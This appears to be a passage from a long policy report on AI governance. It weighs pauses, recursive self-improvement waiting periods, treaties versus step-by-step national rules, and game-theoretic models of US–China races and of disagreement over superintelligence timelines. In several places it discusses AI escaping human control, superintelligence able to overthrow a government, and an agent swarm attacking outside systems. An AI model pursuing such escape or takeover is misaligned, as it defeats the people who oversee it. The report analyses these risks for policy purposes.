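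Anthropic has already begun the first step on its own. Evaluators inside companies could start work long before a treaty was ready, and what they learn might later help governments decide what to inspect in each other's projects.

Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because nobody would have known how to use the time. He compares studying that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much better subjects, and he now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

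But Amodei would let companies in democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, according to Bauschard, who quotes the essay. If American companies slowed by more than that, China could pull ahead. He thinks Chinese developers might then lose control of their AI, or keep control of it and dominate democracies militarily.

The lead may be too short for this plan. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in compute, but Chinese companies are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. By the estimates used earlier, the gap is about 6 to 12 months, while Amodei wants an extra 12 to 24 months. Export controls might widen the gap, and slower American progress would also slow any Chinese companies that copy it. Otherwise, much of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China.

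In November Amodei again called a pause infeasible and undesirable. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China. The two statements are compatible if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, not when it only means a slightly higher test score. For example, one side might hack the other's weapons in ways the victim can't detect or repair.

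Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself, by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming it would obey the Chinese government. This is not quite fair, since Amodei treats loss of control and Chinese domination as alternatives. Bauschard's better point is that a large American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to act. The lead that Amodei wants to use for safety might then provoke the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear.

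### How much time would domestic rules buy?

Amodei's November essay proposes limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a regulator could make the wait much longer. The aim is to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

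In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much these measures would delay two of the AI Futures Project's milestones, the full automation of AI research and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait before each new model is used in AI research | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
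| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to one model after another and weakens the feedback loop between models.

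All these figures are medians from the group's own model, and Lifland says those for the longer wait are very uncertain. They also rest on assumptions that favor that rule, namely that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, a five-month delay is less than half of the shorter period Amodei wants. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, delaying Top-Expert-Dominating AI by a year would require a wait of about seven months.

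Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks safety will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He disagrees with Amodei's essay, which he reads as implying that domestic measures could probably make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, in the project's view. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

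Aschenbrenner would keep the American lead until victory was certain, whereas Lifland would use it to get an agreement. Lifland's plan is risky because the lead might run out before the talks finished. Even the 1963 hotline agreement came nearly eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, longer than a six-month lead would last.

### Which beliefs divide people who share a timeline?

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Lifland all expect, or expected, extremely powerful AI within a few years. They disagree about the size of the lead, how much safety work remains, whether countries could detect cheating, and how bad a rival's victory would be.

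| Question | Aschenbrenner | Amodei | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the American lead? | Could be about two years with much better security | Long enough to allow some slowing | Far shorter than the time needed |
| How much extra time does safety need? | Perhaps some months during takeoff | A year or two would greatly reduce the risk | Many years |
| Could others catch a cheat in time? | Probably not, because breakout is too easy | Uncertain, so coordinate only as far as they can verify | Probably, if governments accept strict checks |
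| How bad would a Chinese victory be? | Possibly a permanent dictatorship | A grave danger to the world | Bad enough to resume the race if talks fail |

The first two answers matter most together. If the lead is longer than the safety work takes, one country can do the work alone, and a treaty adds much less. But if the lead is six months and the work takes five years, even a very careful American project can't finish in time. A short lead doesn't make a treaty easy to reach, though, because near-equal rivals may refuse to pause, as they do in Gan's model.

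What people believe about cheating depends partly on when a pause would start, because inspectors must find smaller and smaller groups of chips over time. Someone could reasonably trust inspections in 2027 but not in 2032.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how much the decision depends on the last question. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, they should build it, because holding back carries twice the expected harm. If it would be half as bad, the expected harms are equal. If it would be a quarter as bad, holding back is better unless the chance that China builds it is above 40%.

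Inspections can lower the chance that China goes ahead, and safety research can lower the chance of losing control, but people still have to judge how a permanent dictatorship compares with human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Aschenbrenner worries that robot police and soldiers who never disobey could remove every threat that has brought down past dictators, so he thinks a Chinese victory might be impossible to undo.

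## Does slow progress favour national rules revised step by step?

Many people who expect AI to change the world slowly want national rules revised step by step, rather than a treaty to halt AI or a race to build it first. If each advance takes years or decades to affect society, governments can watch for real harms, write rules against them and correct the rules that work badly. A binding treaty signed today would rely much more on guesses about what AI will do.

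Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they reject a fast takeoff. Their forecast is close to what Cotra calls no takeoff.

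### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, and people and firms decide whether to use them. Finally, use spreads through society, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention need not speed up the other three.

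Electricity is the main historical example in the case for slow progress. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety requirements slow progress further. The AI program AlphaZero took only hours to learn to play chess better than any human, because it could play against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since developers had to show that the cars were safe on a small scale before testing them on a larger one. Medical tools need careful testing too. One that the software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly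 on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

People may use even popular AI products for little of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. If AI had doubled output in those hours, the gain would still have been at most 3.5%. Better models can't raise average productivity much until people use them for more of their work.

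These lags give regulators time to learn from mistakes. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new limits, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

### The problem Collingridge described

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, people can easily change the technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

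People are bad at foreseeing what a technology will do. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues that people have a very poor record of predicting how others will build and use technologies, as reported in Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from AI in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 was strikingly accurate about the technology, but he later conceded that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

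Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes show up early. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach they call resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from harms that nobody can predict in detail. Governments could fund AI-assisted security checks for schools, hospitals and power grids, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Most of these measures would help whether or not AI caused the harm.

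They also warn that early rules can lock in the wrong categories. For example, a law that classes all AI in insurance as high-risk may treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software that decides claims. They use these examples to argue for flexible regulation, not against regulation itself. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

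### Is a treaty the kind of rule they oppose?

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licences to build models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They don't oppose international agreements in general, and they include more international cooperation among the policies that would help however AI develops.

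They think nonproliferation would require unprecedented international coordination, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also leave a few companies in control. If most products depended on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. These objections apply especially strongly to a treaty like MIRI's, which would be nonproliferation on the largest possible scale. Such a treaty would also be harder to correct than a national law, because the other parties would have to agree to any change.

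In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs but not their account of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) concluded that AI was not normal, because even its developers don't know which dangerous abilities will emerge next. He thought this justified extraordinary government action.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but inspectors could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can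 match the best models within months. They argue that if controls gain only a few months, governments should urgently use that time to strengthen their defences.

Supporters of a treaty would dispute the point about bottlenecks, because chips come from very few factories. They also see falling training costs as a reason to start inspections while dangerous AI still needs many chips.

The two sides also disagree about how to decide under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They think a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a treaty that would ban research. But a government that waits for evidence runs the risk that the first serious harm will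 be too large to recover from.

### Fast proofs and slow productivity

The American economy in 2026 looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

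The figure is good evidence that AI had not yet transformed the economy as a whole. It doesn't show that AI had no effect, since productivity might have grown more slowly without it, and firms may be paying for changes that will only help later. The figure is also a poor measure of danger, because an AI model that could help someone design a pathogen would be just as dangerous even if it added nothing to output per hour.

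Meanwhile, AI's abilities advanced very quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old geometry problem. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described this result and an attempt by Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but still judged AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. But Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that by late November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026), a count posted on the forum LessWrong, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

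These proofs refute the idea that AI's abilities are advancing slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on it. In their September 2025 guide, they wrote that AI's effects would be gradual even if its abilities kept improving rapidly, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view. Mathematics also has unusually few of the obstacles they describe, because a proof needs no factory, patients or permits, and a computer can check it.

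Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay did predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two things, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading others to act against their own interests. Results published in 2026 cast doubt on both predictions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025, about when the essay appeared. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating costs the donor money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly. Neither result clearly refutes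 the predictions, though another year of similar progress may disprove the one about forecasting.

### Is AI research more like mathematics or medicine?

AI research matters more for takeoff speed than any other field. Unlike most mathematics, it needs chips and experiments, but a company can do it in its own data centres without waiting for customers, hospitals or regulators. Most of the lags in the four-stage account therefore come after the research is done.

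In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. STABL will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. The three researchers expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between how well it does on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, AI agents carried out research projects and wrote papers about them, but expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, to give early warning if the gap closes.

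Evidence from inside the companies suggests faster progress. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned share sale that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A company selling shares may want to sound powerful, but it also has a legal duty not to mislead investors. The two findings are compatible, because AI could speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments even if it can't yet produce a good paper by itself.

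### Two rules that governments revised in 2026

The European Union amended its AI Act before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems had begun. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, and this ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The Commission had proposed amending the Act in November 2025, so the revision took about eight months.

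The ban is a good example of step-by-step regulation. People were using a product to hurt others, and legislators prohibited it. The postponement is a weaker example, because the duties had not yet started and nobody could have learned from experience of them. It shows that legislators could change their minds, but not that they did so because of new evidence about harm.

The American government imposed and lifted a major restriction on AI models in 19 days, whereas even the Chernobyl convention took six months to come into force. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and people regained access to them on 1 July, as *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes.

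That speed was possible because one government was dealing with one company under existing powers. Such an order doesn't directly bind foreign developers. Outsiders also had little basis for deciding whether officials had overreacted in June or given in too early in July, so the reversal doesn't show that officials had corrected a mistake.

The order is also not the kind of national rule that Kapoor and Narayanan want. It meets at least two of their three tests for an extraordinary intervention, because the executive acted alone and restricted the maker of a tool instead of the people who might misuse it.

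Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the government is bad at building resilience, which requires Congress to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and businesses to improve their defences. In May 2026 they could point to no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency rules. Slow effects help only if governments notice them and respond, and social media suggests they may not. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, researchers still dispute them, and regulators have been slow to act.

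### Slow progress gives treaty makers time too

If AI takes decades to become dangerous, diplomats have decades to write a good treaty. A slow forecast therefore removes much of the reason to think a treaty is urgent, but also much of the reason to think it is futile.

Slow progress does reduce the expected loss from waiting. In the exponential model used earlier, a year's delay multiplies the chance that an agreement is in time by exp(−1/M), where M is the average wait in years. This factor is the same however long the agreement takes to set up. Suppose an agreement is worth nothing if it comes too late. Waiting a year is then worthwhile only if what governments learn makes the agreement more than exp(1/M) times as valuable.

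| Average wait for dangerous AI | How much better the agreement must become to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 172% |
| 3 years | 40% |
| 5 years | 22% |
| 10 years | 11% |
| 30 years | 3% |

A year of watching how people use AI could easily make an agreement 3% better, but would rarely make it 40% better unless the first version was nearly useless. But governments can gather evidence while they negotiate. The table also assumes that the evidence is about the danger the agreement is meant to prevent, and ten years of data on hiring software might teach negotiators almost nothing about how to inspect a data centre.

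### Harms that cross borders

Slow adoption doesn't delay every danger. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can use a new model immediately, without retraining staff or reorganising a company. For misuse, their argument depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

They are fairly optimistic about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders have both long had tools that automatically find software flaws, and where these tools have become a core part of defence. They also think governments can stop biological attacks at later steps, when an attacker has to buy materials and equipment. But if one country screens orders for synthetic DNA and another does not, an attacker can order from the second, and the resulting disease could spread to both.

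In their original essay, they argued that countries have little reason to race each other into careless use of AI, because accidents mostly harm the country where they happen. They compared AI accidents to nuclear power accidents rather than to nuclear weapons. Chernobyl is an awkward case for this comparison because its fallout crossed borders. The essay also excludes military AI, one of the main subjects states would want to negotiate.

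These cases give governments reasons to cooperate, but not necessarily to limit AI development. They could agree on standards for DNA screening, share information about software flaws or open an incident channel without restricting anyone's research. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that arms control is the right model. It attributes AI's risks to interactions between capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, and notes that many more private companies are involved than in the early years of nuclear weapons. If so, even a treaty with a perfect count of chips could leave much of the danger unaddressed.

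### Can a treaty be as easy to revise as a national law?

Treaties can change too, as the ozone treaty did when governments tightened its limits and added new chemicals. A treaty can also state in advance what evidence would make its duties stricter or looser. The EU's amendment of the AI Act is partly an example of international revision, because the act binds 27 countries. But the EU has a parliament and a court, and its members can pass such laws without unanimous agreement. A treaty between the United States and China would have no such institutions, and either country could block a change.

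Some of that rigidity is useful. A country may accept a limit only because its rival can't drop the same limit next month. The American government restored access to Anthropic's models in 19 days. If China had made a concession in return for their withdrawal, such a quick reversal would have been a serious problem. National rules are therefore better suited to harms that a country can reduce by itself, while a treaty's rigidity is worth accepting when no country will act unless others do.

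### What if the slow forecast is wrong?

Forecasters who expect slow progress don't always rule out fast progress. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, still sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert in an intelligence explosion before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). By his estimate, a plan that works only if progress is slow would have about a 20% chance of failing within little more than two years.

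Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a more immediate danger. He sees a one in three chance that, unless developers slow down, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Congress can take more than a year to pass an ordinary law.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. They recommend that governments prepare to change course, and STABL's tests could show when to do so. But a government that learned of the danger from those tests would still have to pass a law or negotiate an agreement, and it would have less time than if it had started earlier.

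Some preparation has little downside whether progress is slow or fast. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and government experts who understand AI would help a national regulator now, and would help inspectors later if states agreed on a treaty. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience in a national strategy that allows for superintelligence, so the case for resilience doesn't depend on slow progress. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about timelines, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty.

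Other policies, such as support for open-weight models, force a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour these models because they spread power and help defenders, but acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. A government can withdraw a model that runs in one company's data centres, but it can't recall one that millions of people have downloaded, so it may be unable to correct this policy if later evidence shows it was a mistake.

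### Slow arrival and slow takeoff

A late date for AGI does not by itself make trial and error safe. If AGI arrived in 2050 and became superintelligence three months later, regulators would have had more than twenty years to improve their rules for weaker AI, but almost no time to correct a mistake about stronger AI. The EU took about eight months to amend its AI Act, which is longer than the three-month takeoff in this example.

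Suppose AGI arrives in 2027 and takeoff lasts ten years. Governments working at the EU's pace could revise their rules fifteen times before takeoff ended. The early arrival would leave them less time to prepare, but they could observe each new level of ability before the next one appeared. Davidson's estimates imply a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, which would leave time for at most one revision.

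A slow takeoff in economic impact is not enough to favour step-by-step national rules either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI more responsibility only after it has proved reliable in less important work, so dangerous behaviour would show up early. This is a reasonable account of how a hospital or bank might adopt AI, but no customer had to adopt the swarm of agents that attacked outside computer systems in 2026. If such agents became much more capable within a few months, they could do irreversible damage while most hospitals and banks were still deciding whether to use them.

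## What if governments disagree about how soon it comes?

Two governments can reach opposite decisions on the same draft agreement because one thinks superintelligence is close and the other doesn't. Suppose that under a pact to limit AI, two states would each lose 2 units from delayed technology and the burden of inspections. If superintelligence is within reach while the pact lasts, each state would lose 20 units in an uncontrolled race. If it isn't, a race would do no harm. A state that puts the chance of superintelligence being within reach at p therefore expects to gain 20p − 2 by signing.

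A state that puts the chance of advanced AI arriving soon at 50% expects to gain 8 from the pact and wants to join, while a state that puts it at 5% expects to lose 1 and refuses. A deal on equal terms therefore fails, but the first state could get the second to agree by paying it. Any payment between 1 and 8 would leave each state better off by its own estimate. Lower tariffs might serve as payment. AI chips would be a bad choice, because they would help the second state compete in an AI race if the pact broke down.

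If the pact lasts five years and superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any month, a 50% chance that it arrives during the pact means an average wait of about 7 years, and a 5% chance means about 97 years. The pact breaks even at a 10% chance, or an average wait of about 47 years. With these costs, a government could expect superintelligence decades later than its partner does and still find the pact worth signing.

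### When the sceptic has little to lose

Scepticism can also make an agreement easier to reach. If the pact forbids only superintelligence, a state that thinks superintelligence is out of reach gives up almost nothing by signing. If the state loses 2 units from the ban only when superintelligence is within reach, signing is worth 18p minus the burden of inspections.

| Chance that superintelligence is within reach | Gain from the general pact | Gain from the narrow ban, before inspection costs |
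|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 9 |
| 25% | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5% | −1 | 0.9 |

The 5% sceptic would now sign without any payment, as long as inspections cost it less than 0.9 units.

The ban would be hard to keep narrow because inspectors can't observe superintelligence before it exists. They would have to limit chips, training runs or research, which would also restrict ordinary AI. To a sceptic, MIRI's draft treaty, with its low limit on training runs, looks much more like the general pact. A government that signs because it expects the ban never to matter may also spend very little on enforcing it.

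### Pretending to be a sceptic

The payment in the first example gives states a reason to lie. A state that privately thinks the chance is 50% could claim to think it is 5% and ask for compensation.

The political scientist James Fearon described this kind of problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is that each has private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms.

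In the example, a believer that always pays 1 unit gets its pact and gains 7. If it refuses, it gains 8 when its partner is bluffing and nothing when the partner's doubts are real. Refusing is the better gamble if it thinks the chance that the doubts are real is less than one in eight. If they are real, refusing loses both states a pact they would have accepted with a small payment.

Fearon thought that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same conclusions, so he attributed their disagreements to information that only one side had. His explanation fits part of the problem with AI, since companies keep their best models and the speed of their research secret. But forecasters with much the same public evidence still differ by two decades about when AGI will arrive. If the US and China showed each other everything, they could no longer bluff about what their companies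 had built, but they might still disagree about what would come next.

### Promises that a shift in power would break

Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that states can fail to agree even when they have no secrets from each other. If power is about to shift quickly, the state that is gaining can't convincingly promise not to use its new strength later, so the other may prefer to fight before the shift happens.

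Suppose two states share something worth 10 units a year for ten years. The declining state could secure 50 units by attacking now, even after subtracting its losses from the conflict. If it waits a year, its rival will be strong enough to leave it only 1 unit a year. The rival can offer it all 10 units this year, but that brings its total to only 10 + 9 × 1 = 19, so no offer can prevent the attack. If power shifts more slowly, and the declining state can still count on 4.5 units a year after the first, the same offer brings its total to 10 + 9 × 4.5 = 50.5, which makes a deal possible.

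A government that expects a fast takeoff thinks it is in the first situation, while one that expects a slow takeoff thinks it is in the second and may not understand why its rival is so alarmed. This disagreement is dangerous in itself, because the government that expects slow progress might make an offer that it considers generous but its rival considers worthless.

Powell's problem also affects the payment to the sceptic. If the believer pays everything in advance, the sceptic can take the money and race anyway. If it pays in instalments, the sceptic has to trust that a partner with much better AI would keep paying.

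### Does it help to know a rival's progress?

Governments that disagree about timelines could try to resolve the disagreement by revealing how far their companies have got. Models of technology races suggest that sharing this information could reduce or increase the danger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be. More care makes a disaster less likely if the team wins, but it also makes winning less likely. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's abilities and their own.

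A case with two teams shows why. Suppose each team considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Their abilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and taking every precaution lowers a team's ability by 1. If neither team knows any of the abilities, each takes half the possible precautions, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. If both teams know both abilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, because if it took more, it could lose to a rival that took none. A lead of 0.2 therefore leaves an 80% risk. The average lead is one-third, so the average risk rises to 67%.

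But knowledge makes the race safer when the lead is greater than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied a broader range of races in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) and also found that openness can either raise or reduce the risk. On this reasoning, the United States and China should be wary of comparing progress outside an agreement, because the gap between them is probably small. If an agreement limited both, the same information would help each confirm that the other was complying.

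Convincing a sceptic that superintelligence is possible can also backfire. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading state and a lagging one. If both are sure superintelligence is possible and neither fears a catastrophe enough, the leader races out of confidence and the laggard out of desperation. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational for both in more cases, because neither can be sure there is anything to win. A smaller advantage for the winner has the same effect.

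In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), the blogger Noah Smith wants China to become "properly scared" of AI. The model suggests that this would help only if China's leaders feared losing control of AI more than losing the race. A warning about AI could easily produce both fears.

Agreement about the danger may not be enough either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people raced one another while choosing between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices depended on a player's position in the race and hardly on the maximum risk, which varied across three versions of the game. Players in an experiment are a rough guide to how a cabinet would behave, since a cabinet has advisers and far more to lose. Still, the result suggests that two governments may not slow down even if they agree on the odds.

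When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, the firms modelled in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) would stop if their rivals did. But if they can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. Shared beliefs therefore don't remove the need for verification, which is also the weak point in Gan's model of a pause.

### Why a warning can look like a trick

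A government that announces superintelligence is near is usually asking its rivals to do something, often to slow down. It would make the same announcement if it was behind and wanted time to catch up, or if it was ahead and wanted to keep its lead.

Suppose the 5% sceptic hears such a warning. It assumes its rival would certainly give the warning if superintelligence were near, but thinks there is an 80% chance the rival would give it even if superintelligence were far away. The warning then raises the sceptic's estimate only from 5% to about 6%, and it still refuses the general pact. To reach 10%, where signing breaks even, the sceptic would have to put that 80% chance below about 47% instead.

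Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Chinese state media denounced a "Cold War playbook" after Amodei combined his warning about safety with one about Chinese dominance, according to *AI Safety*, a collection of views from the think tank CEPA (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026).

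In September Trump told reporters that people in the US who wanted to put brakes on AI were trying to "stop our progress", according to an Al Jazeera report republished as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes a middle position, recommending that Anthropic's warning be taken seriously but not become a cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

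Even a warning that everyone believes can lead a rival to speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous ability in its own AI and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets others prepare defences. But dangerous abilities appear more often in advanced projects, so a competitor can also infer from the warning that the laboratory may be ahead.

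Laboratories that are ahead lose the most if a competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often. Competitors know this and treat a warning as weaker evidence of a lead. In the model, competitors usually respond unpredictably, speeding up after some warnings and not others. If they always sped up, so many leading laboratories would stay silent that speeding up after a warning would no longer be worthwhile.

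Suppose, for example, that 60% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are ahead, and that a competitor speeds up after a warning only if it thinks the laboratory that published it is at least 50% likely to be ahead. When a competitor speeds up, a laboratory that is ahead loses 2 and any other loses 1. If a laboratory gains 2 by publishing, before its own costs, competitors speed up after half of the warnings. If a subsidy raises that gain to 3, laboratories publish one and a half times as many warnings and competitors speed up after three-quarters of them, so competitors speed up 2.25 times as often in total.

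Ding also found that laboratories' voluntary warnings can reduce the risk of an accident on average, even though they sometimes make a competitor hurry. This holds when a laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. It may not hold if the laboratory has other reasons to publish, such as a large subsidy.

Governments face a harder version of the problem because nobody can verify a forecast the way an engineer can verify a software flaw. A rival may believe the warning's claim that the other side is ahead, which makes it hurry, but doubt the part that would make it stop. A government could make its warning more believable by limiting its own companies first, since a bluffing government would be less willing to make that sacrifice. But the sacrifice has to be large enough to notice. Anthropic's six-week training delay, for example, would probably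 postpone dangerous AI by only days.

### What Washington appears to believe

When Trump talks about "super intelligence", he usually means AI in general. On 22 September he promised the United Nations that he would encourage the technology (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). He was therefore not forecasting superintelligence when he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" in November (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*).

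Trump's other remarks show more about his attitude to warnings than about his timeline. At the United Nations he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026). Four days later he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" and said that a country in the lead shouldn't open up to its rival.

By 20 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Trump was talking of "some joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post whose title also quotes him as saying, "It may be too super." He might have become more worried, or he might have wanted the summit to look productive. None of these remarks gives a date for superintelligence.

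Federal agencies' actions have been more forceful than Trump's statements. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June and tightened chip restrictions on China in November. Both decisions suggest that officials already consider AI important to security, but they could have made them without expecting superintelligence. A dangerous model can help hackers today, and chips are useful to any modern army. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the September order gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition of "super intelligence". That deadline fell in late November. A definition that covered every existing chatbot would confirm that the term is only a new name for AI.

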